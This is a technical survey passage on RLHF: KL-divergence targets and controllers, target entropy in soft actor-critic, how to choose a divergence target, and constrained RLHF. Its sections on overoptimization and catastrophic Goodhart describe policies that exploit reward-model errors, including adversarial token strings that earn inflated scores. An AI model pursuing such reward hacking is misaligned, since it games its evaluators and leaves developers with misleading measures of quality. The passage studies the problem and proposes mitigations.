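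A divergence target is independent of reward scale even when scores aren't normally distributed. Only r/β matters, so rescaling the rewards changes which β produces each policy but leaves the set of policies the same. The formulas are less general. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the reward gain is at most √(2σ² KL) when the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the Gaussian example reaches that bound exactly. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show that for any distribution of scores, the gain is exactly β times the sum of KL(π, ρ) and KL(ρ, π). In the Gaussian case both divergences are σ²/(2β²), which gives σ²/β again. With real scores, the Gaussian figures become unreliable at large divergences. For example, they imply that moving 32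 nats requires an average score eight standard deviations above the reference average, and a reward model may never give a score that high.

With many prompts, it also matters whether a limit applies to each prompt or to the average. Suppose σ is 0.5 for half the prompts and 1.5 for the rest. A controller that holds the average at 8 nats uses a single β of 0.28, which moves the policy 1.6 nats on the first half and 14.4 on the second, for an average gain of 4.5 points. Yang and colleagues' limit applies to each prompt, so it needs a different β for each half. With every prompt at 8 nats, the average gain is 4.0 points. The controller described earlier works on the batch average and reaches only policies that a constant weight can also reach. A limit on every prompt gives a different set of policies.

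### What normalizing the rewards already achieves

If developers scale rewards to a variance of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, doubling the raw scores has no effect, and a fixed weight of 0.25 gives 8 nats in both versions of the example. Comparing a controller with a fixed-weight baseline that uses raw rewards will therefore make the controller look more useful than it is.

Normalization doesn't fully replace a target. Ziegler and colleagues normalize scores across all prompts together, but the divergence depends on how much scores vary among answers to the same prompt. If one prompt's scores are higher than another's by the same amount for every answer, that difference cancels out in Z. When such differences account for half of the total variance, σ² within a prompt is only 0.5, and β = 0.25 gives 4 nats instead of 8. Two reward models with the same overall variance can therefore need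 different weights for the same divergence, because the variance can be split differently within and between prompts.

The shape of the reward distribution also matters. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to 1% of the reference policy's answers and the same low score to the rest. After normalization, the two scores are about 10 points apart. With β = 0.25, the best policy produces almost only high-scoring answers, so its divergence from the reference policy is about log 100, or 4.6 nats, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 8. A target of 3 nats would work here without any knowledge of the shape, but a target of 8 nats would not, because no further reward is available beyond 4.6 nats and the controller would keep lowering β towards zero.

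Developers can account for the shape without a controller by converting a target into a constant weight before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do the necessary calculation with samples from the reference policy. They score the answers, weight each by exp(r/β), and compute

KL ≈ (weighted average reward)/β − log Z

A developer can reuse one set of scored answers for every β and look up the value that should give a divergence of 8 nats. In their tests, the estimate of reward gain typically settled with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, but needed more at small β. Large divergences are hard to estimate because an estimate from n answers can never exceed log n, the value reached when all the weight falls on one answer. With 1,000 answers the limit is 6.9 nats. An estimate of 8 nats needs at least 2,981 answers, and in practice many more.

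### What the equivalence leaves out

The derivation describes the best policy for each setting, but actual training may fall well short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured this gap for a 1-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model responding safely to harmful prompts. They compared PPO and GRPO with best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N stayed close to the theoretical limit for N up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO fell well below it at every divergence, even though the comparison used the best run from an extensive sweep of settings.

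Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the gap to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. Undertraining could explain part of it, since Ziegler and colleagues closed most of a similar gap on 24-token continuations by training longer. The gap is in proxy reward, which training maximizes, so narrowing it would not necessarily raise gold reward.

In an unfinished run, the learning rate and the number of updates also affect how far the policy moves, so a weight calculated in advance can miss the target divergence. A controller can correct that error, but not a shortfall in reward. The history of β also matters, because a run that began with a low weight and raised it later may reach 8 nats with a different policy from one that used the final weight throughout.

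The derivation also gives only one divergence for each β, so it cannot explain why Ziegler and colleagues' runs reached different divergences with the same weight but different seeds. Those differences must come from the training process. They are the best argument for a controller, since neither normalization nor a calculation before training can remove them.

Two policies with the same divergence from the reference model can still differ from each other. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within the KL limit and its reward is within ε of the maximum, its divergence from the best policy is at most ε/β. With β = 0.25, a policy that falls 0.1 points short is at most 0.4 nats from the best policy, so the two are nearly the same. If it falls 1 point short, the bound allows up to 4 nats, half of an 8-nat target. PPO and GRPO can fall far enough short for this difference to matter.

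In Brown and colleagues' experiments, their method, KLQ, did about as well as PPO on the penalized objective, yet a language model acting as judge consistently preferred KLQ's answers. The average divergence can also hide large differences between prompts. A policy that diverges from the reference by 80 nats on a tenth of the prompts and by zero on the rest has an average divergence of 8 nats. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) argues more generally that there is no universal reason to measure distance from the reference policy by KL divergence.

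The three labels are no longer interchangeable when training uses more than one reward model. If the reward is a weighted sum of a helpfulness score and a safety score, the best policy depends on the weights of the two scores as well as on β. A divergence target fixes how far the policy moves, but the developer still has to choose the weights. Setting a separate threshold for each score can determine both the weights and how far the policy moves.

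A target also doesn't adjust for how wrong a reward model is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gold reward lost by training on a proxy depends on exp(error/β). If the proxy scores an answer 1 point too high, the answer gets 55 times the weight it should have at β = 0.25. Doubling all scores doubles the error to 2 points, and a controller that moves β to 0.5 keeps the factor at 55. But if a different reward model has the same spread of scores and errors twice as large, the controller leaves β at 0.25 to reach the same target of 8 nats, and the factor rises to e⁸, or about 3,000. Whether one target suits both models depends on where gold reward peaks for each, which can't be determined from the equivalence.

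### Target entropy in soft actor-critic

Researchers in robot control had already replaced a weight with a target. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an algorithm that rewards a policy for succeeding at its task and for acting randomly, which helps it explore. Its objective adds the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, multiplied by a weight called the temperature. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) revised SAC to set a minimum entropy instead of a fixed temperature. With a finite set of actions, entropy equals its maximum possible value minus the policy's KL divergence from a uniformly random policy. A minimum entropy therefore limits divergence, with the uniformly random policy as the reference.

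The original version needed a different temperature for each task. Haarnoja and colleagues explain that the right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which varies between tasks and changes as the policy improves. They replaced the fixed temperature with a target entropy. The temperature now rises when the policy's average entropy is below the target and falls when it is above. The default target is minus the number of action dimensions (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative). In simulated robot tasks with five seeds each, the new version worked well in every environment, and Haarnoja and colleagues concluded that it largely removes the need to tune settings for each task.

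Later work supports the part of that conclusion about reward scale. *DIME* (2025) adopts a target because the right fixed temperature depends on the range of rewards and the number of action dimensions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), which trains a controller for an underwater vehicle, uses the default target of −18 for 18 action dimensions and reports that the reward scale no longer needs tuning.

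The target still has to be set, though, and Wang and Ni (2020) object in *Meta-SAC* that it replaces one value to tune for each task with another. Their experiments suggest that the default target hurts performance little on easier tasks. Their own method, which adjusts the temperature without a target, matched the target-entropy version on three of them, and a temperature chosen by grid search was only slightly better. On a harder task, controlling a simulated humanoid, their method finished 10% ahead of every alternative. Its temperature fell almost to zero late in training, so a constant target may be too restrictive for that task.

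*Soft Decomposed Policy-Critic* (2023) varied the target for a related algorithm. Values from −2 to 0 worked fairly well in three environments, and a value of 1 made training fail in all of them. Within the workable range, a higher target worked better in one environment and a lower one in the other two.

Tolerance is much worse on more varied tasks. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, tested targets of 98%, 50% and 1% of the maximum entropy on 24 tasks, nearly all of them Atari games. Among these three constants, 50% scored highest on 13 tasks, 1% on six and 98% on five. The wrong choice could be very costly:

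| Game | Target 98% | Target 50% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | 253 | 1,213 | 1,316 |
| CrazyClimber | 3,561 | 2,036 | 113 |
| Frostbite | 54 | 245 | 32 |

Each score averages only three runs, so some of the close rankings are probably noise, but the differences of tenfold or more are unlikely to be.

In Xu and colleagues' MsPacman run, the policy couldn't reach the 1% target of 0.022 nats. Its entropy never fell much below 0.1, so the temperature shrank exponentially. A KL controller with an unreachable target fails in the same way. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues lowered the target in steps during training, each time the entropy had settled near it. This schedule and the constant 50% target each scored highest on eight of the 24 tasks.

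Researchers still have not agreed on one target. *SAC Flow* (2025) sets it to 0, and *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers it during training. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits the total entropy over a whole sequence of actions, and multiplies the default by 20 for two of its eight tasks because the robots in those tasks fall over easily. An automatic temperature doesn't always solve the underlying problem. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025), it improved SAC in only some of the environments that need precise control, and SAC still did worse than PPO there.

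A poor target will probably do more harm in RLHF than in SAC. In SAC, the target mainly governs exploration during training, and Haarnoja and colleagues tested their policies with the average action, which removes the remaining randomness. In RLHF, the divergence stays in the finished model, and too much of it can lower gold reward. RLHF also has no default target that adjusts to the task, whereas SAC's default depends on the number of action dimensions.

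## Choosing the divergence target

An adaptive controller can hold divergence at a target κ, but someone still has to choose κ. The best target is the divergence at which gold reward peaks, but proxy reward doesn't show where that peak is. A curve that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022 gives a rough estimate of where the peak lies and how much gold reward is lost if κ is poorly chosen.

### The fitted curve

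Gao and colleagues described their PPO runs without a KL penalty with

R = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger a means more improvement for each unit of d, and a larger b means the improvement fades sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute the fading mainly to the policy's answers becoming unlike those the reward model was trained on.

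The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

log d* = a/b − 1

The best target is therefore κ* = exp(2(a/b − 1)), and the gain there is b d*. If a/b is 2.5, for example, d* is about 4.5 and the best target is 20 nats. Writing x for d/d* and dividing the curve by its peak gives

R/R* = x (1 − ln x)

Neither a nor b appears in this formula. If the fit is right, a better reward model moves and raises the peak, but the shape around it stays the same.

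The fit has weaknesses. Gao and colleagues chose this form after trying several on all their data, although they also checked that curves fitted at low divergence predicted the results at higher divergence. They had stronger evidence for their best-of-n formula, R = d(a − b d), because they chose it from results up to 6 nats and then tested it at 10. They also doubt the PPO formula near zero, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but makes predictions at high divergence substantially worse.

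### What a wrong target costs

Setting the target to half the best value gives x = √0.5, or about 0.71, and keeps 95% of the peak gain. The table repeats this calculation for other errors in the target. It also includes the best-of-n formula, which has the shape x(2 − x), to show how much the result depends on the choice of curve.

| Target relative to the best | Gain kept, PPO formula | Gain kept, best-of-n formula |
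|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | −195% |

These percentages come from the formulas, not from direct measurement. The figures for low targets may be too high, because the PPO formula probably overstates the gain from the first few nats.

The second column matters because the PPO formula doesn't always fit the data better. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted both formulas to methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as gold reward, the two fits had similar errors. Under both formulas, missing the target by a factor of two in either direction is tolerable, but a fourfold overshoot loses 39% of the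 gain under the PPO formula and all of it under the other.

Under either formula, overshooting the best target loses more of the gain than undershooting it by the same factor, so a developer who is unsure should choose a lower target. Suppose the best target could be 4 nats or 64. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 16 nats, which by the PPO formula keeps 61% of the gain if the best target is 4 and 85% if it is 64. A target of 8 nats keeps 92% and 72%, respectively.

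Under the same formula, targets from 0.35 to 2.2 times the best κ keep at least 90% of the gain, a sixfold range. In the Gaussian example, KL is proportional to 1/β², so the same policies span only a 2.5-fold range of β. The wider range doesn't show that κ is more tolerant, since equal percentage errors in κ and β aren't equally large mistakes. A better comparison is how much gold reward varies over the values of each setting that a developer would plausibly try.

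### Whether the best target transfers

The evidence that a KL target transfers is strongest for policies of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. A larger reward model gave similar results. The larger policy diverged less in the same number of steps, so a stopping time chosen on the small policy would have been wrong for the large one, but a KL target would have carried over.

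Two sizes are weak evidence, though, and later results are less encouraging. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies a bonus for randomness as an alternative to the KL penalty. Its Pythia models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted from the reference policy without immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion model overoptimized severely at similar divergences. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately and the 6.9-billion model was less prone to it. Their methods have no separate reward model, so a larger policy is also a better judge of answers, which may explain why size mattered more than it did for Gao and colleagues.

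Changing the reward model moves the peak. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, a was nearly the same for every reward model size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The best target depends exponentially on a/b. If a/b starts at 2.5, a 10% fall in b raises the best target from 20 nats to 35, but keeping the old target would still give 97% of the new peak gain. If b halves instead, the best target rises to about 3,000 nats, and the old target would give only 29% of the new peak gain. These examples show that a target can transfer between similar reward models and fail between very different ones, although the exact numbers mean little at such a large divergence.

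A developer who keeps the old divergence target after switching to a better reward model still does better than before, but misses some of the available gain. Keeping the old target after switching to a worse reward model can cause overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues found that training the reward model on more preference comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but they found no clean formula relating a and b to the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. One pass over four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not.

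Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for how far the target should rise with the amount of data. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that a policy within K nats of the reference cannot gain more than

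σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt. The best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average, so even perfect use of the data can't beat that value at n = 2pM. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more divergence gives no further improvement. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by log 10, or only about 2.3 nats.

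Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain grows with data. They trained proxy reward models on M comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and found the largest gain in gold reward from best-of-n sampling with each proxy. For the smallest proxies with noiseless labels, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and one in log M explained 99.0%. The two fits are nearly indistinguishable, but both are far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. Exponential reweighting of the reference policy's answers gave similar results.

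The rule can't supply a target in nats, because nobody knows p for a real dataset, and Aouad and colleagues did not train policies. Their proof that the bound is achievable uses an ideal proxy, under which extra divergence neither helps nor hurts. Under a real reward model, extra divergence can make the answers worse. The rule is most useful as a reason to expect the best target to change only slightly when a dataset grows by half or doubles.

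KL targets transfer poorly between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n has a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of at most about 6 nats. Gao and colleagues found that PPO requires far more KL both to improve and to overoptimize, so they advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. Gold reward was more similar across the two methods when they plotted it against proxy reward, which is one reason to consider stopping at a chosen proxy reward instead of a chosen KL.

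Different reinforcement learning algorithms may be closer to each other. Brown and colleagues varied the KL weight for PPO and for their own algorithm and found that the two reached very similar proxy reward at each divergence, but gold reward could still peak at a different divergence for each.

A mitigation can also change the best target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes estimating which answers the reward model's training data covers and keeping the policy among them. This avoided overoptimization at larger divergences than a KL penalty could, for the penalty weights tested. According to the paper, this is because the region where the reward model is reliable doesn't match a region of low KL. A KL limit has to be strict enough for the least reliable direction, so it also blocks movement in directions where the reward model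 is accurate.

Retraining the reward model during the run should raise the target as well. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, assuming that a and b stay constant and that d adds up across rounds. The best total d is then k times larger, and the best total KL k² times larger. With two rounds, a limit of 20 nats from the original policy would become 80. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when each round covers too little distance.

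### Whether the penalty does more than stop training

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, which affects what any divergence target can achieve. In their tests with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size, a penalty raised proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve gold reward, so the gap between the two widened.

If this holds generally, a controller is a way to stop at a chosen divergence, and how β changes during the run doesn't matter. It would be more convenient than ordinary early stopping, because training can continue without the policy moving further from the reference policy, but it couldn't raise the peak.

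Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for PPO, so their warning about hyperparameters matters here. They also observed that PPO's limit on each update, which slows divergence from the starting policy, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. They could not explain this result, which fits poorly with the idea that only distance from the starting policy matters.

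Later evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. Rafailov and colleagues trained with seven values of β and found that, for each method and model size, one curve in d described the win rates well. That supports Gao and colleagues, although DPO and similar methods use β differently. Lambert takes the opposite view, writing that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence but may need more training steps to reach that divergence.

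Ackermann and colleagues found that Reference Resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, can improve performance on Reddit summarization. They attribute the gain to the policy reaching regions where small changes in its parameters barely affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. The gain is hard to explain by distance from the original policy alone, because if gold reward depended only on that distance, a well-chosen constant KL weight should have done as well.

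A small experiment suggests why hyperparameters could matter. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted both the right answer and one designated wrong answer to each problem. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of both accepted answers by the same factor, so training doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

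In practice, the share changed by an amount that depended on the learning rate. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, the average share rose by 3 percentage points at one learning rate and by 60 points at a rate three times higher. Li and colleagues didn't compare runs at equal divergence, and they used a rule-based checker rather than a learned reward model. But the experiment shows that training can end far from the theoretical optimum, depending on the learning rate, and Gao and colleagues tested too few settings to rule out similar effects.

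A KL penalty that starts late in training still needs a good target. *ARMOR* (2026) tested KL penalties in training continued from the point where overoptimization appears, measuring divergence from the best policy so far. Raising the penalty weight to 1.0 made training stagnate, because the penalty then discouraged every change to the policy, including useful ones.

### When no target is safe

Setting a divergence target assumes that a small divergence limits the damage a faulty reward model can do. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this assumption can fail. They treat proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and their result depends on how often the error is extremely large.

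A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. The theorem applies when the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average. In that case, for any reward M and any divergence ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

Suppose that, for large x, the reference policy's answers score above x with probability 1/x³. A new policy raises the probability of scoring above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 0.1%, which alone adds at least 10 points to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. If the tail fell exponentially, as e^(−x), the divergence for the same change would be about 10 nats. With a heavy tail, the policy can choose ever rarer and higher-scoring answers, and the divergence falls towards zero while the average reward stays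 high or grows.

If true quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the divergence is close to zero. The high proxy reward then comes entirely from error, and the answers are no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The proof makes few other assumptions. Each step must just add a token to the text, and the reward must depend only on the finished text, both of which hold in ordinary RLHF. The error doesn't have to be independent of quality. But the proof shows only that such policies exist, and whether training reaches one depends on how it proceeds.

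Lowering κ doesn't exclude these policies, since they exist at every positive divergence. A controller could even make matters worse, because if the policy gets huge rewards at 0.02 nats and the target is 6, the controller keeps lowering β. Kwa and colleagues think that under a KL target, true quality would probably end up near its starting level. A rare exploit can become more extreme without using more divergence, while improving ordinary answers does use more, so training favors the exploit. They argue this from a simple model and don't prove it.

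Light-tailed errors are less harmful, but only under the strong assumption that they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if this holds, and quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises true quality without limit, so overoptimization would never occur. Since Gao and colleagues did observe overoptimization, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. For instance, the features that mislead a reward model may also make an answer worse.

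Kwa and colleagues then measured two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed a more exploitable sequence.

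In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test heavy-tailed rewards, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the order of the answers doesn't change. With a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed as divergence grew.

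In a second test, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack an unmodified reward model with strings of tokens that needn't make sense. The rewards developed a heavier upper tail during training, so checking a reward model on normal answers beforehand is not enough. However, the attack was artificial because the reward model received the raw tokens without the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

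D_α(π, ρ) = log E[(π/ρ)^α] / (α − 1), with answers drawn from ρ

Rényi divergence of order α raises the ratio π/ρ to a power, so it heavily penalizes giving a very rare answer much more probability. Limiting this divergence provably limits proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails, and in both tests gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing. However, the penalty weight was 1 for every order. Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL when α is above 1, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

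A simpler protection is to cap the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, although a cap can distort the goal where extreme outcomes are valuable, as with financial returns. Logging the highest scores in each batch is also useful, because if a few answers supply most of the average reward while the divergence stays low, changing κ won't fix the problem.

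### Finding a target in practice

Choosing a target requires gold evaluations, each of which measures the average gold reward of one policy. If human labelers do these evaluations, they can cost more than the training.

| Method | Training runs | Gold evaluations | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a published target | none | none | similar task, answer length, reward model and optimizer |
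| Train with three targets | 3 | 3 | the best target lies within a 64-fold range |
| Evaluate checkpoints of one run without a penalty | 1 | about 4 | gold reward depends mainly on divergence |
| Fit the PPO formula to two early checkpoints | 1 short run | 3, including the reference policy | the formula holds and the measurements are precise |
| Use a second reward model as the judge | 1 | none by people | the two reward models have different errors |
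| Reweight the reference policy's answers | none | one score for every answer | the trained policy resembles the theoretical best |

Copying is only a starting point, because the right target depends on answer length as well as on the reward model.

The three-target sweep works because the peak is fairly flat. Targets of 2, 8 and 32 nats are spaced by a factor of four, so any best target between 1 and 64 nats is within a factor of two of one of them. By the PPO formula, the closest of the three gives at least 92% of the peak gain.

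One run without a penalty can replace the sweep if Gao and colleagues are right about early stopping. In their runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so among checkpoints at 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps, each should have about four times the divergence of the one before. The developer evaluates them in order, stops once gold reward has clearly fallen, and uses the divergence of the best checkpoint as κ. A fifth evaluation, of a run with the controller set to that target, tests whether the early-stopping assumption holds for this model. Repeating the process with another seed doubles the training and evaluation but reduces the risk of basing κ on an unusual run.

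Fitting the formula to early checkpoints can give a very wrong target if the reward measurements are slightly off. Suppose gold reward is 1.0 above the reference policy at 4 nats and 1.4 above it at 16. Since R/d = a − b log d, these two points give a = 0.65 and b = 0.22, and a best target of about 55 nats. A second measurement of 1.5 would have given 139 nats, and 1.3 would have given 28. A trustworthy estimate needs at least one checkpoint beyond the peak, and by then the developer has done most of the work of the previous method, so fitting saves less work than it appears to.

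Human evaluations are also too noisy to set the target precisely. Suppose people prefer the best policy to the reference policy 65% of the time, and treat the 15 points above 50% as the gain. A target four times too high would lower the win rate by about 6 points, and detecting that drop at two standard errors takes roughly 550 comparisons per policy. A target twice too high would lower it by about 1 point, which takes around 14,000 comparisons to detect. A developer with a few hundred comparisons per policy can find the right order of magnitude for κ and should choose the lower target when two results are close.

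A second reward model can score every checkpoint during the search with little compute and no human labeling. Lambert describes splitting a preference dataset in half, training a reward model on each half, then optimizing the policy against one model and evaluating it with the other. But both models are trained on labels from the same people, so they may make the same errors. If they do, the evaluation will miss some overoptimization and the chosen target will be too high. A small human evaluation at that target and at a quarter of it would catch the worst mistakes.

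Reweighting needs no policy training. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, scored them all with the proxy and gold models, and used the same scores to calculate gold reward and divergence for many values of β. That took about a million gold scores, so it is practical only with a gold model. The method can't measure divergences above log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and gold reward under PPO may peak well above that.

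Tuning β instead of κ needs about as many gold evaluations, because the developer still has to find the same peak, but it can require more training runs. Once one run without a penalty has shown that gold reward peaks near 30 nats, the developer can set a controller's target to 30 nats. With a fixed weight, the developer has to find the β that leads to 30 nats, by calculation or by further runs.

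## Constraining the proxy reward

A developer can limit the proxy reward instead of setting a target for the policy's divergence from the reference policy. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) do this in two stages in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They first look for the proxy point, the proxy reward beyond which gold reward stops rising. They then train a policy to reach that value while staying as close as possible to the reference policy.

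Constrained RLHF is designed for rewards that combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each model may become unreliable at a different point in training, so a single stopping time can be too late for one and too early for another.

### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely a reply matches the wording of the real next line, with credit for synonyms. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts the reply and the real line in the same category, such as questions or pieces of information, and 0 otherwise. Neither reward comes from people's preferences between answers, so the results may not carry over to ordinary reward models.

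The gold reward was an evaluation score that averaged six other metrics, three for overlap with the real line and three for the variety and length of the text. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these metrics to make the score fall when either reward went too high, not to model human preferences. The score is therefore suited to testing whether a method can stop at its peak, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better reply. In one sample conversation, a speaker is upset about being turned down by New York University. The best constrained method replied "What did you do?" and scored 0.65. The PPO baseline asked what the speaker was trying to hide, wrote the speaker's answer as well, and scored 0.62.

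To find the proxy points, they ran PPO on each reward separately, without a KL penalty and with five seeds per reward. The evaluation score rose and then fell in both cases, and each peak gives a proxy point for that reward alone. But if the two rewards are correlated, raising one also changes the other, so they pooled 20 measurements from each of the 10 runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differs from the pair of separate peaks.

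The exact location of this peak is uncertain because the surface is a polynomial of degree 10 in two variables, with at least 66 coefficients, fitted to 200 measurements from only two kinds of run. The peak is also a prediction, since no run had reached that pair of scores. Repeating the fit with five measurements per run left the peak in the same general region.

Every step of this search uses gold reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that waiting for proxy reward to level off can be too late.

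### Learning the weights during training

Once the thresholds are known, training has to balance the rewards against the KL divergence so that each reward ends up in the right place. Moskovitz and colleagues do this with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that training adjusts according to how well the policy meets each constraint. Let v₀ be the main objective, vᵢ the average of reward i, and θᵢ its threshold. If each reward has to reach at least its threshold, the problem becomes

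max over π, min over μ ≥ 0, of v₀ + Σ μᵢ (vᵢ − θᵢ)

In their two best methods, v₀ is the negative KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy takes steps that increase the whole expression, and each multiplier takes steps that decrease it:

μᵢ ← μᵢ + η (θᵢ − vᵢ)

where η is a step size. If a reward is below its threshold, its multiplier grows and the policy works harder on that reward. Once the reward is above the threshold, the multiplier shrinks and the KL term matters more. The adaptive KL controller works on the same principle, with KL divergence as the constrained quantity and κ as the threshold.

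Noise can make the multipliers unstable, so the code passes each one through a sigmoid, σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which keeps it between 0 and 1. PPO then updates the policy with a mixture of advantages. An advantage is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. With N rewards, the mixture is

A = (N − Σ σ(μᵢ)) A₀ + Σ σ(μᵢ) Aᵢ

where A₀ is the advantage for the KL objective and Aᵢ the advantage for reward i. With one reward, the KL term has weight 1 − σ(μ) and the reward has weight σ(μ). Their ratio, which is the effective KL weight, equals e^(−μ). Adding 0.1 to μ therefore lowers the effective KL weight by about 10%, whatever its current value.

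When a reward must stay exactly at its threshold, training must also be able to lower it. For this case, Moskovitz and colleagues replace the sigmoid with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, so that a negative value trains the policy to reduce the reward.

Both functions flatten near their limits, which slows the multiplier's response. When tanh has reached 0.96, its slope is about one thirteenth of its slope at zero. If a reward stays below its threshold for a long time, the multiplier can therefore grow large and take many updates to come down. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this problem by using very little momentum in the multiplier updates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, which rebuilt the method for a single learned reward model, dropped tanh for the same reason and clipped the multiplier to the range from −1 to 1.

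The constraint check also needs a reliable estimate of each reward. Early in training, the network that predicts rewards is inaccurate, and a wrong prediction can make a constraint look satisfied when it isn't. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore compared the thresholds with rewards the policy had actually received.

GRPO needs a further change, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. If the code multiplies a single reward by its multiplier before this step, the division cancels the multiplier. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that with several rewards, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights of the others, so they standardize each reward separately and apply the multipliers afterwards. In a small navigation task with 1% limits on stepping in lava and on running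 low on battery, this made learning more stable than mixing the rewards first.

### At, above or below the threshold

The thresholds can enter the training problem in several ways. Moskovitz and colleagues compared four of them with a PPO baseline.

| Method | What training optimizes | Condition on each reward | Limit on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | lowest KL divergence | at or above the threshold | none, since KL is the objective |
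| ξ-PPO | lowest KL divergence | exactly at the threshold | none, since KL is the objective |
| All-PPO | highest weighted sum of rewards | at or below the threshold | target of 0.5 |
| PPO-SAT | smallest squared distance from the thresholds | none | target of 0.5 |
| PPO baseline | highest weighted sum of rewards | none | target of 0.5 |

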